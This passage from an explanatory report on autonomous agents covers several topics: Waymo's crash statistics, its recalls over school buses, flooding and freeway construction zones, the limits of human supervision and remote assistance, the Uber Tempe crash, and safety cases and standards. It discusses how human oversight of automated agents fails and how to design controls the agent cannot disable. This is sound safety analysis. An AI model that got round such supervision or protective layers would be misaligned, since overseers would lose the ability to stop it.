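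Waymo also counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. NHTSA is investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. This counts as one injury crash in the statistics, which can't show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly on a street full of children and double-parked cars.

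### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash reports and estimates of the distance people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Human drivers crash more often in dense areas, so Waymo weights these figures toward the areas where its own cars drive most.

The benchmark varies greatly by city. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below Phoenix's.

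Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A fleet whose collisions are mostly with other people's cars should be compared with human drivers' rate of crashed vehicles, because comparing it with their rate of crashes would make it look about twice as dangerous as it is.

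The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo most clearly. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use this adjustment, and they show reductions at least as large.

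Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That makes it the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher standard.

Insurance data suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap. In a study of 25 million robotaxi miles that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, the robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Having fewer people inside to injure probably doesn't explain much of the gap either. A robotaxi has no driver and is sometimes empty, but its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that open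 an airbag is similar.

### Who has checked the figures, and what they leave out

The method has passed peer review. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study is part of Waymo's own research programme and covers about a fifth of the miles the company has now driven. Waymo applied the same method to the later miles, so peer review supports the method more directly than it supports the latest numbers.

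Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so others can repeat the calculation. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, who welcomes Waymo's newer benchmarks because they account for place and time of day. His comment supports the approach but isn't a check of the crash results.

Even so, errors in the method seem unlikely to erase the difference. The human injury rate is more than five times Waymo's. To close that gap, Waymo would have to have missed more than 800 injury crashes, or the benchmark would have to be several times too high.

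The larger problem is what a crash comparison leaves out. It doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison doesn't count that crash. (Police data don't count an untouched human-driven car either.)

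The comparison leaves out blocked roads too, including those during San Francisco's power cut. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), which says such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report. The comparison also excludes cars that break a rule without hitting anything. The recall filings, which Waymo writes and NHTSA publishes, are a better source for those violations.

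### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too early because two of the company's goals for them conflicted.

Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no known problem with school buses until a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way, even though the law required it to wait.

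In effect, waiting for the bus was a soft constraint, and a change to the predictions was enough to override it. Testing the new predictions on their own might not have revealed the fault, because it came from how they interacted with an older feature.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while students were getting off. Because the fleet drove two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that it had probably done this before. Waymo found the cause that month and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

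Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car waited until the assistant wrongly answered "No", then drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The November update had dealt with a different cause.

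Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall. Comparing the software with human drivers is fair up to a point, but a software fault can affect the whole fleet.

NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations and Austin's school district recorded 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

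NHTSA's query is not a finding that the software fix failed, and the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it. Counts of the stopped school buses the cars met and the number they passed would be more informative.

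### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as one in which a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The tank agent would make the same mistake if it measured the water at 9.9 m and cut the inflow from 0.5 to 0.3 m per minute. With the drain removing 0.2 m per minute, the level would still reach 10 m, but in a minute instead of 20 seconds, and slowing the rise would help only if the agent used the extra time to stop it.

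Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA required Waymo to describe the final one in an amended filing.

Narrowing the ODD is quick because it doesn't require new driving software. But the car responds to deep water as it did before, so its safety depends on weather forecasts and maps. If a road floods unexpectedly, the car may still drive in. Flooded streets trapped several Waymo cars in San Francisco in November, which shows how hard it is to keep a fleet away from water, although the recall concerned only faster roads.

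### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes went through several rounds in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway trips resume from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
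| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall without a final fix |

The first 13 entries had at least two causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. In the Bay Area, seven cars then drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

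The June update addressed each of these problems by improving how cars recognize construction zones, giving those zones more priority over other hazards, and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents up to 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame that week. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked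 it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The remedy for now is a narrower operational design domain (ODD), as with the floods.

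Before the October incidents, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company's repeated failures cast doubt on how it validates such fixes, and he asked why it hadn't filed them as recalls from the start. The autumn incidents strengthen his case. The June update came after a full review by Waymo's safety board, so the problem wasn't limited to hasty patches.

### Three ways a boundary fails

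A car can cross a boundary because its software didn't perceive it, or because another goal outweighed it. A third kind of failure is a fix that doesn't keep the car from crossing the boundary again. Most of Waymo's cases fit at least one of these:

| Case | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Cars stopped, then left to avoid blocking a vehicle | Outweighed by another goal |
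| School buses after the update | Incidents continued | Fix possibly not sufficient; NHTSA is investigating |
| Flood, April 2026 | The car detected water but only slowed down | Perceived, but the response was too weak |
| Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Cars drove past closure signs | Not perceived |
| Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Cars drove between cones | Not perceived, outweighed, or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Incidents continued after the June update | Fix not sufficient |

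The flood incident fits least well. The software detected the danger, but the filing doesn't explain why the car kept going, so it is unclear whether another goal contributed.

The second recall of 19 November concerned software that detected a boundary and then lost track of it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The tank's protective valve latches to avoid this kind of error, and a car stopped by an officer should likewise stay still until it gets a new signal.

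Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A stricter rule doesn't help a car that hasn't detected the cones, but information from road agencies might. When another goal outweighs a boundary, engineers can make the boundary a hard constraint, so that no prediction about a school bus can justify passing it. This works well for school buses because waiting rarely causes harm. It is riskier on a freeway, where a car that is forbidden to cross a line of cones could have nowhere to go if a truck ahead loses its load.

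When a fix is insufficient, the company has misjudged the cause or tested the fix too narrowly. Closures vary widely in their signs, cones and vehicles, so software that handles the 13 known cases may fail on the next one. The safest response is to keep the car out of those conditions while engineers look for a better fix.

### Why a fleet can injure few people and still break its limits

A car that breaks a rule such as stopping for school buses hurts someone only if other things also go wrong. If, for example, a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 100, a child stepped into its path on one in 100 of those passes, and the car failed to avoid one in 100 of those children, it would hit a child about once in a million encounters with stopped buses. Waymo similarly notes in the school-bus filing that the equipment for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses.

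This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the last protective layer. The layers also aren't fully independent, because a bus can hide a child from the car's sensors until the child steps out, which is one reason traffic is required to stop.

Violations can also be rare per mile and still frequent across a fleet. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one citation for every 1.2 million miles, a distance that would take a person who drives 12,000 miles a year a century to cover. The fleet still received almost two citations a week. It has also grown. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, and the latest recall covers almost four times as many. If the fault rate per car stays the same, incidents rise in proportion to the number of cars.

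Incidents also cluster because the cars share software. The 13 freeway entries in April and May happened on only three days, with five on one and seven on another. When one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it are likely to misread it too. A human driver might follow another into a closed lane, but a work crew wouldn't normally expect seven similar mistakes in a day.

The absence of collisions in the autumn is weak evidence that these entries are harmless. If one entry in four led to a collision, 11 entries would still pass without one about 4% of the time, so the 11 incidents rule out only a collision risk above roughly one in four per entry.

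The crash statistics wouldn't reveal a serious danger either. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so if one in 100 seriously injured a worker, there would be about one serious injury a year. Adding one such crash to Waymo's total would lower its reduction in serious crashes from 95% to about 93%, and the published comparison wouldn't count it because it leaves out freeway crashes. Average safety across all road users can improve while the risk to one group, such as road crews, gets worse.

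### How Waymo and the regulators see the record

Waymo says its cars greatly reduce injuries compared with human drivers, and the crash data support this for surface streets. The company also presents its recalls as evidence that its safety process works. After the spring incidents, it said it had found the problem, voluntarily withdrawn from freeways and informed regulators before it filed the recall, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026).

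AutoConnectedCar argues the opposite, that Waymo repeatedly discovers its vehicles' weaknesses only after incidents on the road. Earlier recalls concerned collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles, and confusion about towed vehicles. The June recall was the company's sixth, and the two in November bring the total to at least eight. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, since a company that hides its defects would have none. Problems that recur after a fix are better evidence, and they are well documented on freeways.

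California and NHTSA can both be right to intervene even if Waymo's crash statistics are accurate and its cars are much safer than human drivers on average. California acted on the hazard to construction workers without waiting for an injury, and NHTSA is asking whether a specific remedy worked.

California's restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, which may be hard to do quickly. In the autumn, Waymo had 11 incidents in 40 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show a tenfold improvement, and longer in practice because incidents cluster. The order also bars Waymo from testing its driverless cars on California's freeways, so the company will have to gather the evidence in simulation, on closed tracks or in other states.

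## Can people supervise these agents?

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a human remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. How well people can supervise an agent depends on how much time they have, and on whether they are paying attention and understand the situation when they are needed.

### Four kinds of supervision

A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, answer when the agent asks for help, or review its decisions afterwards.

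The time a person has to intervene depends on the system. When a pedestrian steps out as a car is travelling at 45 mph, a person has about four seconds to act. A chemical reactor that runs at 80 °C and must stay below 95 °C can allow much longer. If its cooling weakens and the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute, an alarm at 85 °C leaves 20 minutes to act.

| Supervision | Time the person needs | Car: 4 seconds | Reactor: 20 minutes |
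|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Perhaps 20 seconds per action | Impossible | Possible if the agent acts every few minutes |
| Watching with a veto | Constant attention, then several seconds to react | Sometimes in time | Enough time, if the person notices |
| Answering when asked | Seconds for a simple question, up to half an hour for a complex fault | Only if the car can wait safely | Sometimes enough |
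| Reviewing afterwards | Hours or days | Too late, but may prevent a repeat | Too late, but may prevent a repeat |

The reactor's 20 minutes may be optimistic, because a reaction that gives off heat usually speeds up as it gets hotter.

Operators can fall into approving decisions without reading them, even when they have time to read them. Suppose the tank agent makes one decision a minute and one in 10,000 is dangerous. On an eight-hour shift, an operator has to approve 480 decisions. Checking each one for 20 seconds takes two hours and 40 minutes in total, and a dangerous decision comes up about once in 21 shifts. An operator who approves everything unread is right 99.99% of the time, and so will rarely learn from experience that this is a bad habit.

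### How long drivers need to take over

Most experiments on takeover time use a simulator in which the car drives itself until a signal prompts the participant to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so takeover time depends heavily on the driver and the situation.

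The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. In the 304 takeovers in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.3. Drivers also need time to regain control after they respond. Participants in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took an average of 3.12 seconds to react by pressing a button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 195 m in those seven seconds.

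Distraction adds to the delay. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds. Drivers who had been doing something else, such as watching a video, took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds.

Real drivers may well do worse than these figures suggest. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, which is too soon to test the effects of long boredom. Each participant also went through nine takeovers, so they had reason to expect the next one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many interventions on real roads involve no request. In those cases,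 the driver has to notice the problem first.

A car's request for the driver to take over can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations they couldn't handle. The cars issued the request only about half a second before leaving their lane.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The reactor's operator has minutes to respond instead of seconds, but has to work out what is wrong. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle the rare, difficult cases without the practice they used to get from the easy ones.

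An experienced operator can move a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring, the same person may make the process swing back and forth around the target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades when nobody uses it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The same could happen at Yokkaichi, now that operators there no longer adjust the column's valves by hand.

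Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to get a feel for the process. Someone called to the reactor at 85 °C has 20 minutes in total, and may have to act before understanding the fault.

Constant monitoring by people is unreliable. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

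An alarm system therefore has to keep watch, but it can overload the operator. If the cooling fault sets off 40 alarms and the operator needs 30 seconds to deal with each, working through them takes the whole 20 minutes. Bainbridge warns that too many flashing lights confuse operators, but doesn't measure how many they can handle.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. When a reactor fouls, the controller keeps the temperature normal by opening the cooling valve further, until the valve is fully open. An alarm on the valve's position would therefore give an earlier warning than one on the temperature.

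Bainbridge's most troubling point for AI agents is that people may have no good basis for vetoing a computer's decisions. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the operator can't easily tell which decisions to reject. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask if they could stop the AI had a similar problem, because they couldn't easily tell whether its unfamiliar moves were mistakes.

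### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but never correctly classifies her |
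| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would normally be able to notice her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash.

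The software's design depended on her. It held back braking to allow for a false alarm and to give her a chance to take over. If she had waited for the software to recognise the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to take over, less than half the average time in the experiments, so she could prevent the crash only by recognising the danger before the software did.

Uber should have expected operators to become inattentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Five months before the crash, the company had started testing with one operator per car instead of two. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

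Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds.

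### The crashes that safety drivers prevented

Safety drivers look better in Waymo's record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board, and a further 65,000 miles without them. Whenever an operator took over, the researchers simulated what the car would have done otherwise.

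The researchers ran the same software on the recorded sensor data and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with anyone else's actual path. An overlap didn't always mean a crash. If the simulated car braked, for example, a real driver behind it would probably have braked too. So they used models of human reactions to work out what the other road users would have done.

The researchers estimated that the operators had prevented 29 contacts, while 18 others had happened. By this estimate, the operators prevented about 60% of all contacts, including five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag. The numbers are uncertain because a small difference in another driver's reaction time can decide whether a simulated crash occurs, and the models used only one fixed reaction for each situation. The researchers also all worked for Waymo.

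Such saves occurred about once every 210,000 miles, or about once in four years of full-time work for an operator averaging 25 mph. More than 99.9% of the takeovers prevented no contact, though most takeovers were unrelated to safety. Taking over can also cause a crash. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

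When a driverless Waymo taxi encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants. One of them answers a question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice.

In early 2026, seven companies described their operations in letters to US senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck that gets no answer to a request for help will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies.

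Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential, and its fleet has since grown to about 4,500. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it covers refused to disclose how often people intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the vehicles depend on help.

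The companies that disclosed their delays reported one-way averages of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Tesla didn't disclose its delay, but at 10 mph a car moves 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. For a stopped car waiting for advice, a wrong answer is usually more dangerous than a slightly late one.

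All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of the school bus in Austin, and the doubt seems justified. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an obstacle there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question its own software could not answer with confidence.

The office also criticises Waymo for basing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. That can't explain the Austin mistake, because the NTSB says that assistant was in Novi, Michigan. A person can be very useful once the car has stopped and there is time to think. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in the same month as the Austin mistake, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reports.

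### When many cars ask at once

Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds. The cars send 60 requests a minute, which keep 30 assistants busy. The full team can handle 140 a minute, so cars rarely have to wait.

Now suppose a power cut like San Francisco's makes 700 cars ask at once, while the usual 60 requests a minute continue. The team has capacity for 80 extra requests a minute, so the queue takes almost nine minutes to clear. But unfamiliar situations may also take longer to assess, which slows the whole team down:

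| Time per request | Requests handled per minute | Wait for the last of the 700 cars | Time until the queue clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 5 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 75 seconds | 56 | 12.5 minutes | Never, at the usual rate of requests |

If each request takes twice as long, the queue lasts eight times as long, because ordinary requests then keep almost all the assistants busy. The example assumes that no car solves its own problem while waiting, which overstates the delay, and that every assistant can answer every question, which understates it.

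Hiring enough assistants for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. A cheaper measure, which Zoox describes in its letter, is to make fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are overloaded. That reduces new requests for help, but cars already waiting for help still need somewhere to stop without blocking the road.

### A safeguard or a formality?

People who favour human approval see it as the last safeguard against situations that nobody anticipated. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset, though engineers tend to treat it as a liability. Bainbridge partly agrees, noting that written procedures can't cover everything and operators have to fill the gaps. Schwall and colleagues' results also support this view, since operators prevented most of the contacts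 that would have occurred under the software alone.

The opposing view is that approval can become a formality that shifts the blame to the operator. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal Tempe crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

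The operator deserves some of the blame because she was watching a show instead of the road. But Uber gave her a task that people are known to perform badly, watching an uneventful road, and it removed her colleague and rarely checked how she was doing. Punishing her doesn't make the next operator any better at that task.

Official advice to keep a human in the loop doesn't determine which of these roles the human will play. A company could find out by including known bad proposals in simulator sessions and counting how many its supervisors reject. Doing this on the real plant is riskier because, as Bainbridge warns, operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially raises its error rate.

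### What makes supervision work

The process has to leave people enough time for a slow response, not just an average one. Where it doesn't, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she recommends not building the plant. A car therefore needs emergency braking that works without the driver. A reactor can have an automatic trip below 95 °C, so that the worst result while an operator is still working out the fault is an unnecessary shutdown.

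Supervisors also need information that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a reading from a second gauge. Otherwise a false reading that misleads the agent will lead supervisors to approve its bad commands. They must know they can stop the agent without asking permission.

Bainbridge suggests keeping operators in practice with a short period of manual control in each shift, or with simulator training if that isn't feasible. Operators of the most reliable agents may need the largest training budgets, because they get the least practice on the job.

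Reviewing afterwards puts the least pressure on people, but somebody has to do it. May Mobility says it turns poorly handled requests into training simulations. About 23 minutes before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cameras recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Only a live alert could have helped that night, but regular reviews might have exposed phone use on earlier trips.

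## What must be shown before an agent may act, and who decides?

A supervisor who has four seconds to react, or who has watched an uneventful screen for hours, can't make up for an unsafe agent. Most of the evidence that an agent is safe therefore has to exist before it takes control. Engineers increasingly present that evidence as a safety case, and countries differ on whether an outsider has to accept it before the equipment runs.

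### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this tank will overflow no more than once in 1,000 years". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and keeps dividing them until a test record, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

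A checklist records that engineers took certain steps. In a safety case, they must also explain why those steps make the system safe, an approach that suits technology too new to have a good checklist.

The company seeking approval usually writes the safety case itself, which is a weakness. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

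### A safety case for the tank

Suppose the company wants to show that, with the agent setting the inflow, the water passes 10 m no more than once in 1,000 years. The float switch at 9.5 m and its second inlet valve are in place. The argument could rest on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The level reaches the float switch at most once a year (hardest to support) | Simulator runs, a trial in which the agent only advises, trip records |
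| The switch and its valve fail at most once in 1,000 demands | Failure data, regular tests |
| No single fault both raises the level and disables the switch | Inspection of sensors, wiring, power supplies and maintenance |
| A trip stops the water below 10 m | Calculation of the peak, a test with real water |
| The agent can't reset or disable the switch | Network diagram, deliberate attempts to do so |

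One demand a year and one failure in 1,000 demands give one overflow in 1,000 years, provided that the two are independent.

Writing the claims down can expose mistakes. The earlier calculation of a 9.92 m peak assumed a working drain. If the drain is blocked, the water rises 0.6 m while the slow valve closes and reaches 10.1 m. A blocked drain is one of the most likely causes of a high level, so the engineers have to lower the switch or show that the overflow pipe can carry the excess.

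Operating time without a trip can't fully support the claim about the agent. By the rule of three, three years on one tank without a trip would be enough, and 100 tanks would reach that total in 11 days. But 11 days in July provide no evidence about frozen pipes in January. A hundred tanks with the same software and weather also aren't 100 independent tests, and the agent may behave differently after the next update. The company can exclude frost from the ODD, repeat the trial after each update, or add another protective layer so that less depends on this claim.

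Monitoring after release tests whether the claims hold in service. If each tank trips at most once a year, 100 tanks should average no more than about two trips a week. If trips were independent, the chance of ten in one week would be about 1 in 30,000. Ten trips would therefore mean that the claim is wrong or that the trips share a cause, and either is a good reason to return the tanks to conventional control during an investigation. Waymo's June 2026 update rested on a similar claim, that its cars would now stay out of closed freeway lanes, and incidents that autumn showed it was wrong.

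### Standards written for software that people can read

Under IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL bands, engineers should write down what safety software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only that one use, and a developer may depart from it with a justification, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI.

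The process itself is a bigger obstacle for learned components. Nobody can write a requirement that lists every arrangement of pixels that makes up a pedestrian, so reviewers have nothing to compare a network's millions of weights with. Test coverage also becomes meaningless. Ordinary code has branches that run only in certain situations, and testers check that they have run them all. But a typical neural network performs the same multiplications on every image, so one picture of an empty road can exercise almost all of its code.

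ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It grades a hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. A driverless car has no driver, so its developer can rarely lower the grade much by arguing that someone could avoid the harm.

Both standards cover malfunctions, while ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the sensors or the design aren't good enough for the situation. The Cruise crash in San Francisco is an example, since Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it. ISO 21448 requires developers to test the hazardous situations they know about and to search for those they don't.

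The second task has no natural end, but testers can use statistics to estimate roughly how much remains. Suppose they record 10,000 construction zones, sort them into types, and find 50 types that occur only once. A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then predicts that about 50 in every 10,000 future zones, or one in 200, will be of an unrecorded type. Many of these will be harmless, but a large fleet would meet them every day.

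### Standards for AI and for whole systems

Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the vehicle standards to AI components and treats training data as part of the design, so developers have to specify what the data must cover and check that it does. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes, from components that engineers can assess under existing standards to those for which no adequate method is known. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

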